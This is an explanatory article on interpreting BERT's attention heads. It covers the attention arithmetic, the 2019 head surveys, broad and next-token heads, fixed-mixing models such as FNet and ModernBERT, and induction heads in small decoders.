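# Reading attention heads in BERT: what the simple patterns show and where the reading fails

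## BERT and what one attention head computes

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns each word, or piece of a word, in a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It does this largely through attention heads, which run in parallel and let each position in the text collect information from the other positions. The base version has 144 attention heads.

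For every text it processes, a head produces a table of weights showing how much each position draws on each other position. Anyone with a copy of the model can print these tables, and from 2019 on many researchers did. Many heads follow patterns that can be described in a short phrase, such as "looks at the next word" or "looks at the full stops". It is harder to tell whether the phrase also describes what the head does for the model, because that depends on details of the arithmetic.

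### The model and its training

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two model sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters. Nearly all the work on reading heads uses BERT-base. Both sizes follow the encoder half of the Transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. In an encoder, every position can draw on the text to its left and right. OpenAI's GPT, which BERT-base was deliberately sized to match, lets each position draw only on the text before it.

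BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several tokens. For example, "strawberries" becomes "straw" and "##berries", where "##" marks a continuation. The input format also adds two kinds of special token, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] after each text segment, so a pair of sentences enters the model as [CLS], sentence one, [SEP], sentence two, [SEP]. For each token, the model looks up three learned lists of 768 numbers, one for the token's identity, one for its position and one for its segment, and adds them together to get the token's input embedding. Each layer then replaces the token's current list with a new list of 768 numbers, called the hidden vector for that position.

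Google trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a corpus of books (800 million words), using two tasks. In the masked-word task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts the original tokens from the context. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the mask token never occurs when people later use the model. In the next-sentence task, the model receives two spans of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, which is true half the time. It makes this prediction from the final hidden vector of [CLS], and the finished model is right 97 to 98% of the time. Neither task uses grammar labels, so a head that tracks a grammatical relation learned to do so as a by-product of the training.

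The result is the pre-trained model. To apply it to a particular job, a user adds a small output layer and trains all the parameters a little further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. In 2026, encoders like BERT are used for jobs that need a label or a vector rather than new text, such as sorting documents, tagging names and matching search queries to pages. Researchers also still study BERT. McCormick (2025) tried a new way of finding what a head responds to on BERT's early layers, where he expected patterns to be more syntactic, before moving on to GPT-2. Reading attention patterns also remains a common starting point for studying heads. For example, HeadVis, a 2026 tool from the Transformer Circuits Thread (a series of interpretability articles by Anthropic researchers), groups example texts by the largest attention weight they produce in a head.

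### One head, step by step

To update position i, an attention head multiplies the hidden vector at i by a learned matrix to get a query, a list of 64 numbers. It also multiplies the hidden vector at every position, including i, by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for that position, each 64 numbers long. (The length is 64 because 768 numbers are divided among 12 heads.) The head computes these vectors only by multiplying and adding, but people often find it useful to think of the query as what a position is looking for and the key as what a position has to offer.

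Next comes a score for every position j: the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The head divides each score by 8 and puts the scores through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and they sum to 1:

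αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / 8)

The 8 is the square root of 64, and the same divisor appears in the walk-through of BERT's heads in KDnuggets' *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (2019). Vaswani and colleagues explained why a Transformer needs it. If the entries of a query and a key are like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two lists of 64 has variance 64, so scores at least 8 above or below zero are common. Scores that large push the softmax's outputs close to 0 or 1, and they suspected that the gradients used in training then become extremely small. Dividing the scores by 8 brings their variance back to 1.

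The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix that turns the 64 numbers back into 768. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that one can do these last two operations in the opposite order. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so it makes no difference whether the output matrix acts on the total or on each value separately. The output of the head at position i is therefore

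yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here x is a hidden vector, Wⱽ and bⱽ produce the value, and Wᴼ is the head's part of the output matrix. The transformed vector f(x) is what a position would add to the output if it had all the attention weight. The head's output is a weighted average of these vectors, and the attention weights give only the proportions.

For example, suppose the text is the single word "stop", so BERT's input is the three tokens [CLS], "stop" and [SEP]. To keep the numbers short, queries and keys have four entries (so the divisor is 2) and hidden vectors have two. All the values are invented. The head updates "stop", whose query is (1, 2, 0, 1).

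| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.042 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.21 |
| stop | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.114 | (8, −6) | 10 | 1.14 |
| [SEP] | (2, 2, 1, 2) | 8 | 4 | 0.844 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The weights are e¹, e² and e⁴ (2.7, 7.4 and 54.6), each divided by their sum, 64.7. [SEP] gets a weight of 0.844, but would get 0.980 without the division by 2. To get the head's output, (1.29, −0.18), we multiply each f(x) by its weight and add the results.

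The layer adds this output to the hidden vector at "stop", which is called a residual connection. If the hidden vector was (10, 4), it becomes (11.29, 3.82). In the real model, the other eleven heads of the layer add their outputs in the same step. Because the outputs are added, a position keeps most of its own content even when a head gives that position hardly any weight. Here the head's update has a length of 1.30, compared with 10.8 for the vector it changes.

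Layer normalisation then rescales the 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread and applies a learned scale and shift. Next, a feed-forward block expands the 768 numbers at each position to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to 768. This block has its own residual connection and layer normalisation. It processes each position separately, but it can change the heads' output a great deal. For this reason, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, warned that the patterns of individual heads do not give the full picture.

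### Pattern, contribution, effect

People say that a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. This phrase makes it easy to confuse three different questions about a head.

A head's pattern is how it distributes its weights across the tokens. In the example, 84% of the weight from "stop" goes to [SEP], so a picture of the head would show a thick line from "stop" to [SEP] and little else.

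Kobayashi and colleagues measure each position's contribution to the head's output as the length of the vector it adds, αf(x). "stop" contributes 1.14 and [SEP] contributes 0.42, because the transformed vector f(x) is twenty times as long for "stop" as for [SEP]. The example is extreme by design, but the lengths of f(x) also vary in the real model. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, within a head, their standard deviation averages 22% of the mean. In head 2-4, the most uneven one, the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. Even contributions don't describe the output exactly, since they are lengths of vectors that may point in different directions. The three in the table sum to 1.77, but the output has a length of only 1.30 because the vectors partly cancel.

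The effect is how the model's output changes if someone alters the head. The table can't show this. A head may add a large vector that later layers never use, or one that another head in the same layer also adds, so that removing either head changes little. To find the effect, a researcher has to change the head's weights or output, run the rest of the model, and compare the results. The effect also depends on which output the researcher compares, such as the guess at a masked word or the label that a fine-tuned model assigns.

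An ordinary run of the model produces a head's attention patterns. Computing its contributions also requires the value and output matrices, and measuring its effects requires a new run for each change. This difference in effort probably partly explains why the early work was mostly about patterns.

### Two surveys from 2019

Sorting heads by eye began with a blog post, *Deconstructing BERT* (Vig, 2019). Vig adapted a visualisation tool to BERT and used a pair of sentences about buying strawberries to illustrate six patterns: attention to the next word, the previous word, identical or related words, identical or related words in the other sentence, words that help predict the current one, and the special tokens. He compared such pictures to Rorschach tests and called his readings preliminary. Two larger surveys followed within the year, and both tried to measure the patterns he had described.

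Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, worked with pre-trained BERT-base. They took 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each with two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, put them in BERT's usual format without masking any words, and saved the attention map of every head. An attention map is the full table of weights for one head and one text. For a segment of 128 tokens it has 16,384 entries, and the 144 heads together give about 2.4 million, so nobody can read them all and some kind of summary is unavoidable. Clark and colleagues used averages. For each head they computed the share of weight on the current, previous and next token, the share on [CLS], on [SEP] and on periods and commas, and the entropy of the weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. They also measured how far the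 weights of each pair of heads diverge on the same tokens, and found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike. (The formula for attention weights in their paper leaves out the division by 8.)

Clark and colleagues wanted to find out what information BERT had learned, and they said they were not explaining its predictions. They therefore counted a head that tracks a syntactic relation as a finding even if the model does not always use that head in a later task. In the terms above, most of their survey is about patterns, although it includes a gradient-based check that gives some evidence about effect.

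In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) instead fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They then labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, using five classes that built on Vig's observations. In the descriptions below, each row of a map represents a position the head updates, and each column represents a position that receives weight.

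| Class | What the map looks like | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Stripes: nearly every row puts its weight in the same few columns | Attention to [CLS] and [SEP] |
| Diagonal | A line parallel to the main diagonal | Attention to the previous or next token |
| Vertical plus diagonal | Both at once | A mix of the two |
| Block | Squares, one for each sentence | Tokens spread their weight within their own sentence |
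| Heterogeneous | No fixed shape; it changes with the input | Anything else, possibly linguistic relations |

Four hundred maps are too few to estimate how common each class is, so Kovaleva and colleagues trained an image classifier, an eight-layer convolutional network, on the labelled maps. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on them (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They then used it to sort the maps for up to 1,000 examples per task. The heterogeneous class ranged from 32% of the maps for MRPC, a task on spotting paraphrases, to 61% for QQP, a task on spotting duplicate questions from Quora. A later account of these results on TOPBOTS adds that at least a third of the heads attend simply to [SEP] and [CLS].

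Kovaleva and colleagues treated the heterogeneous share as an upper bound on the heads that could capture more than adjacency and separators. This seems right, because the class is whatever remains after the regular patterns are removed, and so includes noise as well as anything meaningful. The claim that fewer than half of the heads are heterogeneous, which Rogers and colleagues repeat in their survey, holds for most tasks but not for Quora.

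These percentages need care for two more reasons. First, the classifier sorts maps, each produced by one head on one text. A head can produce a striped map for one sentence and an irregular one for the next, so 32% of the maps does not necessarily mean 32% of the heads, or about 46 of the 144. Second, the bound does not limit how much grammar the heads could carry. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects, the candidates they found had diagonal maps, because the two words are so often adjacent in English. The map alone therefore cannot show whether a head links verbs to subjects or simply attends to the previous word.

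Both surveys found that a large part of BERT's attention goes to special tokens and neighbours. Their numbers are not interchangeable, because one reports average attention weights in a pre-trained model and the other reports shares of attention maps in fine-tuned models. Kovaleva and colleagues also measured the effect of disabling heads on task scores, but only in the fine-tuned models.

### Head numbers belong to one trained model

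Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its place in the layer, so head 8-7 is head 7 of layer 8. Layers are numbered in the order they run, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its twelve heads, so swapping two heads, with all their parameters, would leave the model's output exactly the same. Which head ends up with which pattern depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained model, so head numbers carry over to fine-tuned copies reasonably well, but Kovaleva and colleagues found that the attention maps of the last two layers change the most on every task except the Quora one.

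This causes a practical difficulty, because Google released more than one BERT-base. The cased model keeps capital letters, the uncased model lowercases all text, and the two were trained separately. Kovaleva and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues, and Vig all used the uncased model. Clark and colleagues don't say which one they used, but they remark that a similar pattern of attention to [SEP] occurs "for the uncased BERT model" too, which suggests that their main results come from the cased one.

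Their code suggests that they used the uncased model instead. In Clark's *attention analysis* repository (2019), every example command that specifies a model uses the uncased one, and the program lowercases text by default. Vig's post also hints at this. His example of a head that attends to the next word, in the uncased model, is "layer 2, head 0". If he counts both from 0, that is head 3-1 in the numbering used here, which is also the example that Clark and colleagues give for this pattern. Two separate training runs could produce such a match by chance, but it would be something of a coincidence. Still, none of this shows which model produced the published figures.

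So a head number from Clark and colleagues might not refer to the same head in a study of the uncased model. Readers can check by running the head on a few sentences and seeing whether the reported pattern appears. The repository's output stores the maps in arrays that count from 0, so finding a head there means subtracting 1 from both numbers. Head 8-7, for example, is at index 7, 6.

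## A head that spreads its attention over the whole sentence

Clark and colleagues use head 1-1 as their example of broad attention. A picture of it shows faint lines from each token to nearly all the others. They found such heads mostly in the lower layers, especially the first, and describe their output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors", a blend of the whole sentence that ignores word order. That description follows from the arithmetic if the attention weights are nearly equal. It is less clear whether BERT learned to make this blend or uses it at all.

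### Measuring breadth

Clark and colleagues measured how broad a head is by the entropy of its weights. For the weights that update position i, this is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if one token has all the weight, and it is largest, at ln n, if all n tokens have equal weight. For a segment of 128 tokens, the maximum is ln 128 = 4.85 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of tokens that would produce the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. The weights for "stop" in the worked example (0.042, 0.114 and 0.844) have an entropy of 0.52 nats, equivalent to even attention over 1.7 tokens.

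The broad heads typically put at most 10% of their weight on any one word, but a head can meet this limit and still spread its weight quite unevenly. An equal share among 128 tokens is 0.8%, so a word with 10% has nearly thirteen times that. A head could also stay within the limit by dividing all its weight equally among ten words, which gives an entropy of 2.30 nats.

Entropy also doesn't show which tokens get the weight, so that has to be read from the attention map itself. Clark and colleagues found that the weights that update [CLS] have an average entropy of 3.89 nats in the last layer, the same as even attention over about 49 tokens. But a head would have the same entropy if it put about a third of its weight on one [SEP] and spread the rest evenly over the other 127 tokens.

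Broad heads are also common in BERT-large. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020) describes each of the model's 384 heads by 21 numbers, which record how much weight the head gives to the token itself, to special tokens and punctuation, and to tokens at various distances. It then uses a clustering algorithm to sort the heads into four groups. One group, with about 100 heads (26%), has broad attention and is found mainly in the first layers.

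### What an average keeps and what it loses

Suppose a head's weights are exactly even. Its output is then

yᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) = f(x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the hidden vectors. The second step works because f only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds a fixed vector, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after. The head adds the same vector to every position, and that vector depends on the text only through x̄.

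In layer 1, the hidden vectors are the input embeddings, so word order can enter the average only through the position vectors, and their average depends only on the length of the text. Two single-segment texts with the same words in a different order therefore have the same average. (BERT rescales each embedding before layer 1, so in practice the match is close rather than exact.)

"The nurse thanked the driver" and "the driver thanked the nurse" contain the same words in different orders. Suppose we ignore the special tokens and the position vectors, and give f(x) invented values of (1, 0) for "the", (4, 1) for "nurse", (0, 3) for "thanked" and (−1, 6) for "driver". In both sentences the five vectors sum to (5, 10), so an even head adds their average, (1, 2), to every position. A head that put all its weight on the previous word would add (4, 1) to "thanked" in the first sentence and (−1,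 6) in the second, and later layers could use the difference to work out who thanked whom.

Averaging also weakens whatever the words don't have in common. If 128 vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is about an eleventh as long as each of them. A direction that most of the vectors share survives almost intact. An average can therefore carry the topic of a text fairly well, and the presence of particular words more faintly. A single "not" makes up less than 1% of the average over 128 tokens, and the average doesn't show which verb the "not" belongs to.

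The model as a whole doesn't lose the word order, because the residual connection preserves each position's own vector. The head adds shared context to that vector, and the feed-forward block can then combine the two. This could help with a word like "bank", whose meaning depends on whether the rest of the text is about rivers or money. The weights of a real broad head are also not exactly even, so its output can contain a little information about order.

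### A learned summary, or a pattern left over from the start of training

BERT may have learned to use head 1-1 to give every word a rough summary of the sentence, or training may have barely changed the head's weights. Before training, every head's query and key matrices contain small random numbers, so all the scores are close to zero and the softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. A head that still spreads its attention almost evenly after training may never have learned which tokens to select.

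Both readings can be true of the same head. Even if training leaves the queries and keys close to their starting point, it can still change the value and output matrices, which determine what goes into the average. An unselective pattern therefore doesn't show that a head is useless.

Three checks would help separate the readings. A researcher could compare the head with its state before training, to see whether the small departures from even weights are new and depend on the words. They could measure the length of the head's output, since a summary that adds almost nothing to the hidden vectors can't matter much. They could also replace the output with its average over many texts, which removes only what is specific to the current sentence, and see how much worse BERT predicts masked words. This last check could miss the head's contribution if other heads in the layer compute similar averages,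 because they would compensate for its loss. Heads in the same layer do tend to be alike, and Clark and colleagues suggest this may be due to attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making all their attention weights equal, a common test of whether a head matters. This barely changes a head whose weights are already nearly equal, so its output may still be important even if the model's score stays the same.

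This holds for a head whose attention is close to even, but not for every head classified as broad in a survey. Guan and colleagues tried both kinds of disabling on a BERT-large model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, without retraining it. Setting the weights of all the broad heads to zero lowered accuracy from 82.85% to 79.92%, and making their weights equal lowered it to 74.68%. As a group, these heads mattered only modestly for the task, but an exact average was worse than no output. Guan and colleagues conclude that the attention values of these heads are trivial, which seems too strong given a loss of eight points. The broad heads did tolerate equal weights better than the other groups. The same change cut accuracy to 53% when applied to the heads that focus on special tokens, and to 1% when applied to those that focus on nearby tokens.

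Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, made attention uniform in every head in one layer of BERT-base and gave the model 13 kinds of grammar test, such as choosing between "is" and "are" for a masked verb. With layer 1 uniform, no score fell by more than three points, and two rose significantly. (Their headline result is an improvement on 8 of the 13 tests, where a test counts if changing any one of several layers helped.) BERT can apparently handle these tests without the learned attention weights of its first layer. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those weights, because Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the value matrices with the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged.

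More recent work on search supports this. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) studied models that read a query and a document together and score how well they match. The researchers blocked all attention between the document's own tokens, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. In two of the models, performance started to drop only when the block reached about layer 7 or 9, but in the base-sized model it dropped earlier. Mixing the document's words in the first few layers therefore matters little for this task. Ranking may be an easy case, since matching individual words already helps a lot, and the models still ranked far better than chance with the block in every layer.

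### Models with fixed or local mixing

If sentence-wide mixing is useful but needs no selection, a model should do reasonably well with mixing weights that never depend on the words. Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) built such a model, *FNet*, by keeping BERT's general design but replacing the attention in every layer with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula with nothing to learn. They trained several variants from scratch and fine-tuned them on the GLUE tasks.

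| What mixes the tokens (base size) | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Attention in every layer (BERT) | 83.3 |
| Fourier transform, with attention in the last two layers | 80.6 |
| Learned mixing weights that are the same for every text | 77.0 |
| Fourier transform in every layer (FNet) | 76.7 |
| Fixed random weights | 56.6 |
| No mixing at all | 49.3 |

The last score leaves out one task on which the model failed completely. FNet keeps 92% of BERT's score and trains 80% faster on graphics processors. It scored 95 against BERT's 93 on SST-2, which asks whether a single passage is positive or negative, but about 72 against 84 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. This is roughly what we would expect if unselective mixing conveys which words are present better than how they relate.

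FNet is not a test of plain averaging, though. Along the sequence, the transform computes

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

for each k from 0 to N − 1, where N is the number of tokens and n their position. For k = 0 every factor is 1, and the result is the plain sum of the vectors. For every other k, the factors vary with position, so the output retains the order of the words. Lee-Thorp and colleagues found that the model did just as well without position embeddings. The poor result with random weights also shows that access to every token is not enough by itself. What FNet does support is the weaker claim that much of the mixing in a BERT-like model can do without weights chosen for each text. Attention helped most in the final layers, which fits with BERT having its broadest heads near the bottom. But these models learned to work with fixed mixing from the start, and BERT may have come to depend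 on something else.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ModernBERT, an updated encoder designed for texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Only every third layer has global attention, in which each token can attend to the whole text. In the other layers, a token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens, 64 on each side. In a trial on 100 billion tokens of training text, this arrangement ran much faster than global attention in every layer and gave "identical downstream performance".

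The trial suggests that two thirds of the layers can do without direct access to distant text, but it is weaker evidence about head 1-1 than it may seem. The window is as long as the segments that Clark and colleagues used, so a "local" head in ModernBERT can still spread its attention over a whole sentence and usually over several. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, makes the same point about its own inputs, which average 101 tokens. ModernBERT's first layer is also global.

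Even that may hurt performance on long documents. In a retrieval test that represents each document by a single vector, ModernBERT-base scored 27.4 against 34.3 for GTE-en-MLM, another long-text encoder. The gap almost disappeared (44.0 against 44.4) after fine-tuning on long documents. Warner and colleagues list local attention and GTE-en-MLM's longer training on long texts as possible causes.

Later work still mixes local and global attention. The Turkish encoders in *Mecellem Models* (2026), trained from scratch on 112.7 billion tokens, use local attention in two of every three layers. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026), Li and Cotterell studied models that, unlike BERT, read only the preceding text. They proved that global and local attention can each recognise patterns that the other can't, and in their experiments, models with both did better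 than models with global attention alone. Models may also need less detail about distant text than about nearby text. In *RATTENTION* (2025), language models that combined a 512-token window with a form of attention that needs less computation averaged 68.2 on a set of tests, against 68.4 for full attention.

### Two senses of global aggregation

People sometimes say that a broad head "aggregates" the sentence. This can mean that the head gives weight to tokens all over the text, or that its output contains information from all over the text. The second is possible even if the head's weights are narrow, because in later layers each hidden vector already contains information from other positions. ModernBERT depends on this, since after a global layer a vector can carry information from thousands of tokens away, and the local layers that follow can pass it on.

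The two senses coincide for head 1-1. No earlier layer has mixed the input embeddings, so a head in layer 1 can collect information from the whole sentence only by giving weight to all of it.

In BERT's last layer, attention from [CLS] is broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the next-sentence task, which takes the final vector of [CLS] as its input, so that attention there has to gather information about both texts. This is plausible, because in most layers the entropy from [CLS] is close to the average over all tokens, and a rise specific to [CLS] in the last layer doesn't look like the effect of a head that training barely changed. But eleven layers have already mixed information across the tokens, so [CLS] could in principle get a summary of both texts from one or two vectors. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why the attention is broad. ModernBERT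 could be used to test the explanation, since Warner and colleagues trained it without the next-sentence task and the last layer of the large version uses global attention. If the task makes attention from [CLS] so broad in BERT, the entropy from [CLS] should not stand out in that layer.

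## A head that attends to the next token

Head 3-1 gives most of its attention to the token right after the one it is updating. Its attention map shows a thin line just off the diagonal, which puts it in Kovaleva and colleagues' diagonal class. Clark and colleagues found five heads in BERT-base that give more than half of their attention to the next token on average: one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, and two in layer 2. Four other heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give more than half to the previous token.

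Nine of 144 heads is a small share, but the pattern is strong. In a segment of 128 tokens, a token that gets half of a head's weight gets 64 times what it would if the weight were spread evenly. The average hides some variation, since a head could reach 50% by giving the next token half its weight at every position, or all its weight at half of the positions and none at the rest.

Unlike the nearly even weights of head 1-1, this pattern can't be left over from the start of training, so BERT must have learned it.

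### How a head can compute an offset

A head uses the same query and key matrices at every position. For the head to attend to the next token, these matrices must make the query at position 5 match the key at position 6, the query at 6 match the key at 7, and so on. Token embeddings alone can't produce these matches. In "the dog saw the cat", the two copies of "the" have the same token embedding. Without position embeddings, a head in layer 1 would compute the same query for both, so they would have identical attention weights, although one should attend to "dog" and the other to "cat". *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) states more generally that a head without position encoding cannot learn a diagonal or off-diagonal pattern.

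BERT does add a position vector to each token's embedding. To see how a head could use it, suppose that two of the numbers in the hidden vector place each position on a circle, 60 degrees further round than the position before. The key matrix passes these two numbers on unchanged, and the query matrix turns them by 60 degrees. The query at position i then points in the same direction as the key at position i + 1. If the matrices also scale the numbers suitably, the score after the usual division is

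sᵢⱼ = 10 cos(60° × (j − i − 1))

For a text of six tokens, the head updates position 2 with these weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Attention weight | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The next position's score is only twice that of each of its two neighbours, but it is higher by 5, so the softmax gives it about 148 times as much attention weight as either one. Rotating the query 60 degrees in the opposite direction would make the head attend to the previous token instead.

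One circle isn't enough for a longer text, because position 9 has the same angle as position 3 and would get the same score. Adding a second pair of numbers that turns more slowly fixes this. If it turns 10 degrees per position and the head scores it the same way, position 3 gets 20 points in total and position 9 gets 15. Over 36 positions, the next token receives about 97.5% of the weight.

The original Transformer built its position vectors from sines and cosines in roughly this way. According to *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021), its designers expected this to make fixed offsets easy to learn. BERT instead learned its position vectors during training, and nothing forces them into a circle, so the circle is only an illustration. A model could still learn something similar by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) raise this possibility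 for their own small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found strong translation invariance in the position embeddings of existing models, meaning that the relation between two positions depends mostly on the distance between them. The property also appears in the embeddings' effect on attention, and it increases during training. A head needs something like this property for one pair of matrices to work at every position. The finding makes the rotation explanation plausible for head 3-1 but doesn't show that the head works that way.

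Head 3-1 also receives its input after two layers of mixing, so the position information has to remain in the hidden vectors through those layers, and through seven layers for the previous-token head in layer 8. Many newer models avoid this problem with rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys in every layer, by angles proportional to the token's position. *Round and Round We Go!* shows a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B and finds that positional heads of this kind rely mostly on the fastest-turning pairs. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the fastest pair in the open model Mistral-7B completes a turn every six tokens, which is very close to the 60 degrees per token in the example.

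### What the copied neighbour could be for

At each position i, a perfect next-token head would add f(xᵢ₊₁), a transformed version of the next token's vector. The head's value vector has far fewer dimensions than the hidden vector, so f loses much of the next token's information, and the attention pattern doesn't show what f keeps. The two next-token heads in layer 2 could have almost the same pattern even if one copied the next word's identity and the other its part of speech.

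A later head could use the copied neighbour in several ways, though Clark and colleagues did not test which. The neighbour could help it interpret a token, since "straw" means something different when the next token is "##berries". It could also help with guessing a masked word, which is easier to guess from the words beside it than from most others. Neighbours can also help identify grammatical relations. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences that Clark and colleagues used, the word to the right is the correct grammatical governor for 70% of nouns that modify another noun and 72% of auxiliary verbs.

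BERT probably depends on such heads, since BERT-large failed almost completely when Guan and colleagues evened out the weights of its nearby-token heads. But because the failure was almost complete, we can't tell from it what BERT uses these heads for.

### Translation models with fixed neighbour heads

If these heads depend only on position, their weights could be set before training. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tried this in encoders with six layers of eight heads. They fixed seven heads in every layer and let the model learn the eighth. Three of the fixed heads put all their weight on the current, previous and next token respectively. Two more cover the rest of the text, one to the left and one to the right, with more weight on nearer tokens. The last two cover the whole sentence, one weighted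 towards its end and the other towards its start.

A head with fixed attention weights doesn't need queries or keys, but it can still learn what to copy. Consistent with this, the model lost 2.8 million parameters, about as many as the query and key matrices of the 42 fixed heads would contain. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translation task | Training sentences | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 1 learned head only |
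|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |

With 2.9 million training sentences, the small losses from fixing seven heads are not statistically significant. The fixed patterns help when there is little training data, presumably because the model doesn't have to learn them. Also fixing the eighth head, so that it always attends to the last token, hardly changes the scores.

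Raganato and colleagues then disabled one pattern at a time throughout the trained encoder. Disabling the previous-token heads lowered the scores on the two 2.9-million-sentence tasks by 3.05 and 3.26 points, and disabling the next-token heads lowered them by 2.08 and 1.36. Disabling the learned heads lowered them by less than a point. Disabling the heads that attend to the current token, which the residual connection already preserves, made almost no difference. The learned heads mattered somewhat for words with several meanings. Without them, accuracy on two tests of German words whose English translation depends on context fell from 83.4% to 81.6% and from 77.2% to 75.7%.

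So a translation encoder can work well when most of its attention depends only on position, and such an encoder relies heavily on neighbouring tokens. But these models adapted to the fixed patterns during training, and the experiment measures only how attending to neighbours affects the final score, not how the model uses the information it copies from them.

### A previous-token head with a known reader

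Researchers have traced this pattern further in decoder models, which predict each token from the ones before it. These models cannot attend to the next token, so their equivalent of head 3-1 is a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues found a head that attends mainly to the previous token in the first layer of a small decoder with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. Several heads in the second layer, which they call induction heads, use the information this head copies to continue repeated sequences.

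Take a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head updates "Dursley" by copying information from "Mrs". The hidden vector at "Dursley" now also records which word came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs". The query matches the key at "Dursley", because that key reflects the copied "Mrs".
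3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies it, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

If the previous-token head gives all its weight to the token before j, and we ignore normalisation and the other heads, the induction head's key at j is

kⱼ = (xⱼ + f(xⱼ₋₁))Wᴷ = xⱼWᴷ + f(xⱼ₋₁)Wᴷ

where Wᴷ is the induction head's key matrix and f belongs to the previous-token head. The second term does the matching. It produces a high score when token j − 1 is the same as the current token, whatever token j is. The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until an earlier layer has moved some.

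Elhage and colleagues checked this account on random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right place. They also multiplied the matrices along the path and found that the products had mostly positive eigenvalues, as they expected if the path matches a token with itself. A later correction to their diagram of the connections showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the three steps.

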